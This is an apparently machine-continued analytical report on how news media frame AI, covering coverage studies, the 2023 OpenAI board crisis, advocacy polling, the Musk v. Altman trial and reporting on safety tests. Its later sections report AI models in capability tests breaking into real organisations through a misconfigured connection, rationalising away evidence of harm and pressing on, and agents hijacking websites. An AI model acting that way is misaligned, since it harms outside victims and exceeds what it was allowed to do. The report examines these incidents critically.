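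The people journalists cover also influence framing by promoting frames of their own. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It identified three main debates in which people push rival frames: how developers create AI, whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Amodei's essay was an attempt to win the debate over whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

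Headlines tend to mention the danger but omit the details of the remedy. Isaac's article reported that Amodei wanted global cooperation on rules and independent auditors to check the companies. None of the September headlines above mentioned either, though most mentioned the slowdown. Fortune (2026) noted that headlines about an earlier essay by Amodei, published in January, concentrated on the risks it described. Few headlines have room for a judgement like Fortune's that the essay was as much a marketing message as a call to action.

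Headlines can also change tone from one day to the next. Roe and Perkins (2023), quoted by Nielsen, described 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI as "oscillating" between the promise of solving society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

### What content analyses have found

Researchers often study news coverage through content analysis, sorting many texts into categories and counting them. Most such studies of coverage before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 found that it favoured AI. A review of 30 studies, conducted by Brause and colleagues and cited by Nielsen, found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found that five American newspapers discussed AI's benefits more than its risks. Nguyen and Hekman identified 14 frames in four outlets' coverage from 2010 to 2021. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) lists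 Nguyen and Hekman's work among several studies in which journalists often treated ethical questions about AI as practical or procedural problems rather than moral ones.

Worry about AI predates ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of New York Times coverage of AI, up to 2016. Anthis and colleagues report that Fast and Horvitz found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for uses such as healthcare. Biały and colleagues describe the same study as showing a shift from optimism to criticism.

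In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund measured how news coverage of AI changed after ChatGPT's release. They counted semantic frames, which are much smaller than news frames, since a single word such as "risk", "harm" or "safe" can trigger one. Danger-related frames rose from 1.76 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 2.19 per cent after it, an increase of about a quarter. These percentages are shares of all semantic frames, so they do not show what proportion of articles were about danger. The researchers also found more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" with no further explanation, which leaves readers unable to tell whether the writer means human extinction or a biased hiring tool.

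Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which risks journalists cover. They collected 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dated January 2022 to October 2024. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they identified negative effects of AI in 12,385 of them. Among the American articles in this group, 37.3 per cent covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, such as rising inequality, and 31.1 per cent covered misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Another category, failures of AI safety, ranged from unreliable chatbots to extinction and appeared in 20.0 per cent. An article could count in several categories.

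Priorities differed between countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles but 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones, and the United States had the lowest share of articles on misuse. Priorities also differed between American outlets, which Allaham and colleagues grouped using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Risk | Share of articles in left-wing outlets | Share of articles in right-wing outlets |
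|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left-wing and right-wing outlets raised different concerns within the same risk categories. Right-wing outlets' articles on discrimination included complaints that chatbots are biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On safety failures, left-wing outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break, and right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. The study illustrates these differences with examples rather than counts. Right-wing outlets supplied only 5.8 per cent of the American articles, or about 460. The researchers also could not collect paywalled articles, so newspapers that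 depend on subscriptions are probably under-represented.

### Alarmist or promotional?

Critics fault the coverage for opposite reasons. Bonilla, who writes for the conservative site NewsBusters, accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse". Nielsen concluded from the academic research that reporters tend to follow industry sources and often take their claims at face value. Content analysis can show whether frightening stories dominate, but not whether they are alarmist, because that depends on how dangerous AI really is.

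Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI were less often negative than those on other subjects. They analysed 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 that mentioned it in passing or matched the search by accident. The articles came from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used language models to rate each article's tone and infer its moral. In North America, an estimated 33 per cent of articles about AI were negative, compared with about 41 per cent of those on other subjects. That 33 per cent was more than twice the share in any other region.

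Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution in North American coverage comes from a general habit of negative reporting. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common there than elsewhere, and the gap fell to 5.0 points after they adjusted for tone. The adjustment may remove too much, since warning about AI is itself likely to make an article negative. The comparison with other news avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence for their view.

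Allaham and colleagues' figures suggest more worry, though mostly not about human extinction. Using GPT-4o, they identified a good or bad effect of AI in 20,935 articles, and a negative effect in 59 per cent of those. The most common harms were economic harm, environmental harm and misuse by people. So the complaint that fear of extinction dominates AI news fits parts of September 2026 better than it fits 2022 to 2024.

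The complaint that coverage promotes AI is strongest for certain subjects. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and social media posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. Their tone was generally positive and became more so. Most items covered isolated cases rather than wider consequences, and those that mentioned risk usually treated it only as a matter of information quality. Piper and Pearman likewise found North American coverage more favourable for healthcare, finance and computer chips than for politics, media and entertainment.

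Coverage also varies by type of outlet. Allaham and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which business newspapers were more favourable to AI than national newspapers. Nielsen cites research from Canada, where journalists covered AI more as business news than as science and few critical voices appeared in the established media. Someone who reads the financial pages and someone who watches the evening news could therefore disagree about whether media coverage of AI is too fearful or too favourable, even if both accurately describe the coverage they see.

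Coverage also changes over time. SAN describes a cycle, proposed by researcher Felix Simon, in which a new technology sets off wild expectations, journalists present it as utopian or dystopian, and more careful reporting follows months later. None of the large article collections extends beyond 2024, so the tone of coverage during the 2026 disputes has not been measured. It may well have been more negative, because AI models had broken into real companies that summer and AI companies' own leaders were asking for a slowdown.

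A single article can be both alarmist and too trusting of the industry. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, argues that the technology industry itself persuaded the press to spread doomsday claims. A warning that AI agents might seize the internet implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and a reporter who repeats it without checking has accepted a company's account of its own technology. Bode goes too far in treating the September coverage as almost baseless, because the break-ins were real. Even so, researchers who measure only the tone of frightening coverage will miss any influence the industry had on it.

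Coverage can also help companies by making their plans seem unavoidable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by Magalhães and Smit of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less simple hype than critics claim, but the newspapers repeatedly presented AI's impact as inevitable and its direction as uncertain, sometimes comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Magalhães argues that this serves the big technology companies because it leaves little room for people who want to resist how the companies are introducing AI.

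### "Not the odds, but the stakes"

Jay Rosen, a retired journalism professor at New York University, summed up advice for covering elections as "Not the odds, but the stakes." In Journal of Political Inquiry's *For Jay Rosen, American Press Needs to Become More Pro-Democracy*, Rosen explains that the odds are who is likely to win and what the polls show, while the stakes are the consequences of the result. Rosen spent months before the 2024 presidential election urging newsrooms to follow this rule, according to Darcy's *Journalism professor’s six-word mantra is a blueprint*. Rosen later said the slogan had changed nothing.

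In *Jockeying for attention*, published by the Reynolds Journalism Institute, Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl cite research that "horse race" coverage of elections exaggerates the strengths of whoever leads and the weaknesses of whoever trails. They see the same tendency in articles about companies falling behind in an AI "arms race". The race metaphor also suggests a fixed track and steady progress, which AI does not have. In *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, Roth (2026) made a similar argument about coverage of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, using examples from 104 newspaper articles. Roth argues that journalists often wrote that the lawsuit would shape the future of AI but hardly ever examined whose future was at stake. He gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how often the articles framed the lawsuit as a contest.

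In covering the September slowdown call, a reporter focused on the odds would ask whether Altman and Musk will keep their word and which company might lose its lead. A reporter focused on the stakes would ask what the companies would do with the extra time, who would check that they had slowed down, and what could happen to everyone else if they did not.

The rule applies less well to AI than to elections, because the race is one of the dangers. A company that fears falling behind may cut its safety testing, and Roth and Voitl themselves cite a report in Time that safety research was "taking a back seat" as competition grew. Reporting on the race can therefore be reporting on the stakes, as long as the journalist explains how competition affects safety. The stakes are also hard to report well. A journalist on a deadline can confirm in minutes that Musk agreed with Amodei, but not whether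 AI agents could take over the internet in six months. This is probably one reason the contest frame is so common.

Journalists also have good reason to cover personalities. On 12 September, four men changed the declared position of the biggest AI companies in a few hours, with no vote and no new law. When so few people have so much power, the public has an interest in whether they are honest, what they want and whom they are trying to beat. Axios (2026) saw this value in Musk's trial, which it said revealed an industry consumed by the power struggles and profit motives its founders had once warned about. Roth objects that stories about powerful people turn everyone else into bystanders.

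Both points can be right, because only some personal details help people judge how a leader will use power. Whether Altman was candid with OpenAI's board bears directly on whether anyone can oversee the company, unlike the clothes he and Musk wore to court, which Roth found reporters describing.

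## Coverage of the leadership disputes at OpenAI

Altman's candour first became news on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board named no incident, then or in the days that followed. Reporters were covering one of the year's biggest business stories without knowing what the board was referring to, and several explanations circulated before anyone could check them.

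### Six days in November

OpenAI's announcement mentioned a "deliberative review process" and listed the four remaining directors: Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On that first day reporters could establish who had fired Altman and who would stand in for him, but not what he had allegedly hidden. The Associated Press (2023) asked the company what the lack of candour was about and got no immediate answer.

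By that night, news coverage was discussing safety anyway. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) reported that Altman had clashed with directors, especially Sutskever, over how fast to develop AI, how to sell it and how to limit its harm to the public. Bloomberg attributed this to one unnamed person with direct knowledge. The article also reported two facts that could suggest other explanations: Altman was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars for a separate chip company, and OpenAI had cut Sutskever's responsibilities a month earlier.

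The Information's *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* (2023) reported that staff had argued about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. At a staff meeting after Altman's firing, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the removal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Some employees took the question to imply that Sutskever thought Altman was putting sales ahead of safety. The board had not told employees why it fired Altman, so they were guessing.

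Both headlines were carefully worded. "Followed" and "before" mean only that the disagreements came earlier than the firing, which would be true even if safety had played no part in the decision. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the disagreements caused the firing. Meanwhile, the prediction site Manifold Markets had started taking bets on the board's reasons for the firing, Bloomberg noted.

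On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, became the first to deny the safety explanation. He told staff in a memo that the board's decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communication". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed the memo in full, which let readers see how odd it was. Lightcap was not on the board, and he ruled out these causes "definitively" even though he wrote that executives were still talking to the directors to understand their reasons.

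Newsrooms that did not know why the board had fired Altman could still report on whether he was coming back, so much of the coverage framed the dispute as a contest. Fortune (2023) kept a running account of the weekend, citing a New York Times report that Altman was pitching a new company to investors, a Forbes report of a pressure campaign, and a Verge report of talks between Altman and the board. Fortune could not tell whether the campaign and the talks were connected.

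The directors explained their decision on Sunday night, but only to staff and without citing a specific incident. The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023) quoted a memo, signed by all four, in which they wrote that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, had learned of the firing one minute before the public did.

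Hours later, Emmett Shear, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, issued a second denial. Shear (2023) posted that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job and that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". One person replied, "What was it then? Asking for humanity." Shear's denial was narrower than Lightcap's because it covered only specific disagreements. The directors might still have stopped believing what Altman told them about safety.

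By Monday afternoon more than 95 per cent of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned, and Sutskever had apologised for his part in the firing. In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Casey Newton reviewed the official explanations and found the story as confusing as it had been on Friday. Newton argued that the board's silence had made Altman "the protagonist and hero of this story". This seems right about the coverage, but it also helped Altman that he was popular with staff and posted constantly. Newton thought the board would have lost even if it had explained itself well.

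Some reporters had better sources by then. The Atlantic published an account by Charlie Warzel and Karen Hao, who was already researching a book on OpenAI. Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, read it as strong support for the theory that the dispute was a conflict between safety and the push for speed and sales. In an early New York Times account, which Deccan Herald carried, three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he worried that Altman was neglecting the dangers of AI. Two of them said he also resented his diminished role. These sources could explain Sutskever's thinking, but he needed the votes of three other directors, whose reasons remained unclear.

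OpenAI agreed on 21 November to take Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Around then, Reuters, citing anonymous sources, suggested that a research advance called Q*, a system that could do basic mathematics, had played a part in Altman's firing. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) recounts how other sources soon cast doubt on both the size of the advance and its connection to the firing.

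The second explanation has held up better. The New York Times reported that the directors had been feuding for more than a year, partly over who should fill empty seats on the board. Willison called this the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation". According to reports summarised by CJR, Altman had confronted Toner over an academic paper he found too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, and had then tried to remove her from the board. So the public first got a detailed account of the directors' grievance at about the time the dispute was ending.

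The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, counted how often cable channels mentioned OpenAI or Altman. Its *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* shows that the ouster produced the year's largest burst of mentions. Business channels mentioned the company more than general news channels did, although Fox Business and CNN were almost level. The count does not show how many segments were about safety or how many people were watching. It does suggest that American cable viewers were most likely to hear of OpenAI during the week of the ouster, when hardly anyone could explain why it had happened.

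### What later accounts established

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the firing resulted from a "loss of trust" between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board's original statement, which gave almost no detail, had accurately described its reasons. Reporters had spent days looking for other explanations.

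Fortune (2024) reported that WilmerHale found that the board had the right to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released a summary of the investigation but no written report, so outsiders could not see what had destroyed the trust between Altman and the board. An ABC News story carried by Good Morning America still described Altman's exit as "unexplained".

The details came from the people involved. The Decoder relayed an account in which directors talked to each other and realised that Altman had misrepresented some of them as wanting Toner removed. In May 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

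Two years later, Murati and Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit. A lawyer asked Murati, the former chief technology officer, whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023. She paused for a long time, then answered "Not always", as Reuters reported in The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's shortcomings as a leader.

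Toner's account shows how both explanations from the first weekend could be partly true. If a chief executive misinforms directors about safety checks, their complaint concerns both candour and safety. A board cannot keep a company to its mission with bad information, whatever it thinks of the latest product. There is less support for the simpler explanation that cautious directors fired Altman for going too fast. WilmerHale rejected it, and TIME's *2023 CEO of the Year* (2023) reports that the board also rejected it at the time.

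Each of these witnesses had an interest in the dispute. Toner had lost her seat, and WilmerHale was working for a board that had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back. They agree that the directors no longer trusted Altman, so that finding is fairly secure, but they disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to the distrust. Many journalists continued to see the firing as part of a longer struggle. *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, described it as the culmination of years of tension between people alarmed by AI and people who saw a chance of profit and prestige. That may be a fair account of the company's history without explaining why the board voted to fire Altman.

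### Two polls by a campaigning pollster

Soon after the firing, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank, surveyed 1,238 registered voters online about it. The survey ran on 29 and 30 November 2023 and had a margin of error of ±3.9 points. AIPI's *New Poll* reported that 59 per cent thought the "leadership chaos" at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation of AI, while 13 per cent thought it reduced the need.

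The gap is far too wide to be due to chance, but it is less clear what it measures. Someone who had wanted strict rules for years could truthfully answer that the firing increased the need for them, so the 59 per cent includes both people who changed their minds and people who saw their existing view confirmed. It probably also includes people who had barely heard of the episode and were reacting to the question. AIPI's announcement gives no figure for how many respondents had followed the news.

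The same poll also asked about effective accelerationists, whom AIPI described to respondents as a group who want to do everything possible to speed up AI and who believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. Given this description, 65 per cent viewed them unfavourably and 13 per cent favourably. Few voters can have had an opinion of this small movement before the poll, so their answers were mostly reactions to AIPI's description.

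AIPI's *Poll* describes a second survey, of 1,089 registered voters on 18 May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded its long-term safety team. Respondents first watched videos of the company demonstrating its new model, GPT-4o. AIPI also told them that safety researchers had left, that the team had been disbanded, and that Leike, its departing head, had complained of too few resources and OpenAI's preference for new products. AIPI does not mention telling respondents the company's side.

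After the videos and the briefing, 52 per cent had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI. With a margin of error of ±5.2 points, the true share could be anywhere from about 47 to 57 per cent, so the poll does not establish that a majority disliked the company even under these conditions. AIPI compared the figure with the 54 per cent who viewed Microsoft favourably and the 61 per cent who viewed Google favourably. The comparison is uneven because it sets an unfavourable share against favourable ones, which is not enough to calculate net favourability, and because AIPI describes no similar briefing on complaints about Microsoft or Google.

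AIPI also asked respondents directly whether the news had changed their view of OpenAI. 47 per cent said it made them view the company less favourably, 9 per cent said more favourably, and 44 per cent said it made no difference. This question comes closer to measuring the effect of the safety story, but people are unreliable judges of how their own views have changed. Someone who already disliked OpenAI may choose "less favourably" to express that dislike. The question also doesn't measure how much views changed, so a slight loss of trust counts the same as a complete one.

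To measure the effect of the news, AIPI would have needed readings from before that week, in the same words and from the same kind of sample, with no videos or briefing beforehand. It would also have needed both readings for a company outside the story, so as to remove whatever was happening to opinion of technology companies in general:

effect = (OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (Google after − Google before)

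If unfavourable views of OpenAI had risen from 40 to 48 per cent while those of Google rose from 30 to 33, the estimated effect would be 5 points (8 − 3), assuming that views of the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. AIPI's sample was too imprecise to detect a change of that size. If two separate polls each had a margin of ±5.2 points, the change in OpenAI's rating alone would have a margin of about ±7.4 points.

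Pollsters could not have scheduled such a poll around the November 2023 firing, because it surprised even Microsoft. They can measure the effect of an event like that only if they already ask the same question every week or month. Alternatively, AIPI could have briefed a random half of its May sample and compared the two halves, which would at least have isolated the effect of the briefing.

AIPI openly campaigns for regulation. It says it exists to show that the public has valid concerns about AI, to advocate "guardrails and oversight" and to help lawmakers slow the technology down. It can still count responses honestly, but its aims matter more when it chooses what to ask, what to tell people first and how to describe the result. Its director, Daniel Colson, said in 2023 that the public was "saying loud and clear" that it was inappropriate to trust AI's developers to make it safe, but the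 question about the firing did not cover whether developers could be trusted with safety.

The second poll also found that 59 per cent thought the latest events strengthened the case for regulation, the same share as in November. The events were very different, an unexplained firing and the end of a safety team, and AIPI gave respondents far more information about the latter. The match could easily be a coincidence, but it could also have arisen because both questions mainly measured how many voters already favoured regulating AI.

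### Musk v. Altman

The questions about Altman's honesty returned to the news in the spring of 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, dismantle the for-profit company and award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, as John Ruwitch reported in Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

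In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyer Steven Molo argued that the company had abandoned its commitments to safety and to sharing its technology openly after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and had wanted to control it, that his donations had come without conditions, and that he had started a rival, xAI, a year and a half before suing. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* presented the central question as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

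Much of the testimony was about character. While cross-examining Altman, Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said Altman misled or lied to people. The jury also saw evidence that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that did business with OpenAI. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he generally stayed out of decisions where his interests might conflict.

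Altman also had defenders. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and Bret Taylor, the chairman, said Altman had been open about his conflicts of interest. Musk drew criticism as well. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported testimony that he had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development.

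The jury settled none of this because its nine members decided unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it. The jury therefore never ruled on the claim against Microsoft. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that it also never ruled on OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the argument that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a competitor. Musk said he would appeal.

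### A contest of elites?

Roth complained that reporters treated the trial as a contest between powerful men, and some of the coverage fits that description. KQED's *Inside Elon Musk and Sam Altman's Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) described two of the richest men in technology who "duke it out" in court. Semafor reported that Musk's odds on the betting site Kalshi had fallen from a 58 per cent chance of winning at the start to nearly 20 per cent by the end of closing arguments, and WIRED ran a story about the cushions people sat on at the trial.

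The New Republic took the criticism further, adopting Hao's argument that feuds among the technology elite distract from local fights over things like data centres. On this view, the amount of attention journalists gave the trial was a bigger problem than how they covered it. Barakat had already identified a "hero vs. villain" pattern in the New York Times' AI coverage of early 2024, before the trial.

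A good reply to much of this criticism is that the court did have to judge character. Gonzalez Rogers said that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), whose reporter had seen no decisive document in two weeks of evidence. Molo told jurors of Altman: "If you don't believe him, they cannot win." Reporters who wrote about honesty were describing the case that both sides had argued. The judge also ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, so reporters would have found little about the danger of advanced AI in the proceedings.

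The reply covers the testimony better than it covers the betting odds or the cushions. It also treats reporters like jurors, who may consider only the legal questions before them, though reporters can also ask what the same evidence means for people outside the courtroom. The Associated Press article *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) used the testimony to examine whether an AI developer can follow any aim besides making money. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) quoted a trial lawyer, Ray Seilie, on how far a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public, a question the verdict had left open.

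### Whether the trial changed opinion

Many journalists were sure that the trial had done damage. *In OpenAI-Musk Trial, Altman, Musk and AI Were All Tarnished* (2026) made that judgment in its headline. Field (2026), in *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people*, wrote in The Verge that opinion of the industry was already sinking and that the trial's "parade of untrustworthy executives" made the industry look worse. The Reuters article on lasting scars relied on a lawyer and a financial analyst. It focused mainly on whether investors, who read trial transcripts when most people do not, would trust Altman when OpenAI sold shares to the public.

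No pollster appears to have published comparable polls of opinion on Altman or Musk from before and after the trial. The closest figures come from Morning Consult. Its yearly comparison of AI brands ended in April 2026, and Musk did not testify until 28 April. Its 6 May survey took place during the testimony, but it was a single poll and asked about AI leaders as a group.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, repeats its questions each year. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was only one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the parties' views of AI companies had since diverged. But Axios published the 2026 results in the same newsletter as its analysis of the verdict, so the interviews almost certainly took place before the jury's decision. The next ranking will be the first conducted entirely after the trial, but it will also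 reflect the summer's AI break-ins and the September call for a slowdown.

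## How journalists and news anchors explain technical safety questions

Reporters at Musk's trial could judge witnesses by listening to their answers, much as the jurors did. Reporters covering a safety test have less evidence to judge by. They may have an afternoon to summarize a long technical document in a few sentences, and the company that ran the test usually wrote it. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, covered Anthropic's first disclosure within a day. Its account of the incidents came almost entirely from Anthropic, and Chan could hardly have interviewed the victims, because Anthropic had not named them.

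Chan followed the usual practice of writing "Anthropic said" throughout. With this attribution, readers can see whose account they are getting, but not whether it is right. About six weeks later, Anthropic changed an important part of its account.

### Whom to ask

Journalists can ask an expert outside the company, but outsiders often see only what the company shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written about the risks of its own models. The reviewers, writing for METR, worked solely from that internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, and METR expects different terms in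 future. Still, a journalist who wrote only that independent experts had reviewed the report would leave out that they relied solely on Anthropic's account and that Anthropic could have blocked publication.

Journalists can report the limits of an investigation in a few words. *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a September 2026 Reuters article published by KSL, mentioned in passing that METR had only partial access to company data when it investigated OpenAI's break-in.

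The same article mentioned a Reuters story from a week earlier, which revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to make the hijackings public. Such reporting is slow and expensive, but it can uncover incidents that companies would rather not discuss.

### Expert disagreement and false balance

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one of them. The best-known example is news coverage of climate change. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) studied 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural causes explained it, although climate scientists largely agreed that humans were contributing.

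AI researchers have no similar agreement about existential risk, so a reporter cannot simply side with the majority, and it is hard even to say what most of them think. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasts headlines about AI "doomers" with a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

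Grace and colleagues (2024) got a more alarming result in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by asking 2,778 researchers for probabilities instead. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still worry most about disinformation now. But a journalist could use one survey to report that researchers are not worried about extinction and the other to report that up to half of them are.

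Both surveys are also getting old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) warned that the London team had questioned researchers in summer 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had arrived. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023. Neither can show what researchers thought after AI models had broken into real companies.

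A debate between one guest who is sure of disaster and another who dismisses it would leave out the typical researcher's view. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. A reporter could instead give the range of views and say roughly how many experts hold each. Equal time makes more sense on questions of value, such as whether companies should give up some of AI's benefits to reduce its risks. It makes little sense on settled facts, such as the fact that the machines in Anthropic's tests had a working internet connection.

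### What a percentage measures

Reporters also have to explain what a number refers to, and Anthropic's disclosures show how easy it is to get this wrong. In July, the company found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. By September, it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. Anthropic then built a simulated version of one of the tests, in which its model Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

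A journalist could use these figures to make Claude look almost perfectly safe or extremely dangerous. The first two mostly reflect how many records Anthropic searched, and in most of those runs the model probably had no open connection to misuse. The 80 per cent figure describes one model in a situation designed to bring out the behaviour, without the public product's safeguards. Two newer models were willing to do it about 30 per cent of the time. None of the figures measures the chance that Claude will attack somebody in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but has not quantified the risk.

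In April 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CBS that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI taking control from humans. This forecast is a well-informed person's judgement and is not based on a set of trials. Audiences need to know this, because a percentage looks the same whether it comes from a thousand tests or one expert's intuition.

### From report to headline

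All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they attacked real systems. In July, Anthropic explained that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. The company was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

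The September report was more critical of the models. Anthropic's researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The researchers also re-ran the incident involving the newest model. That model had stopped in the original incident but kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

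Anthropic identified two alignment problems from this: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it is on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also regretted "making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's written reasoning. The misbehaviour was limited in that each model worked alone, pursued only the task it had been given and did not try to hide what it did. Anthropic still thinks properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents.

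Headlines about these events varied widely. Fox Business ran one of the mildest, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine used stronger words in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026). Tom's Hardware mentioned the internet connection in the very long headline of *Anthropic's Claude hacked three real-life companies during security capabilities test* (Ferreira, 2026). After the September report, Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026) relayed a story from The Register.

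The table compares six headlines with the facts as Anthropic reported them in September. The first four appeared before that report, so their writers could not have known about the two alignment problems.

| Headline | Kept | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkewicz, July: "accessed" | The test; real organisations | The force of the break-ins; the misconfiguration | Nothing |
| Chan, July: "hacked" | The test; the break-ins | The misconfiguration | Nothing |
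| Muncaster, July: "escaped" | The test; the break-ins | The misconfiguration | An escape |
| Ferreira, August: "hacked" | The test; the break-ins; the internet access; the victims' weak security | That Anthropic had told the models they were offline | Bots "running rampant" |
| KSL, September: "hacking incident" | The fourth incident; the failure to find it earlier | The test; both alignment problems | Nothing |
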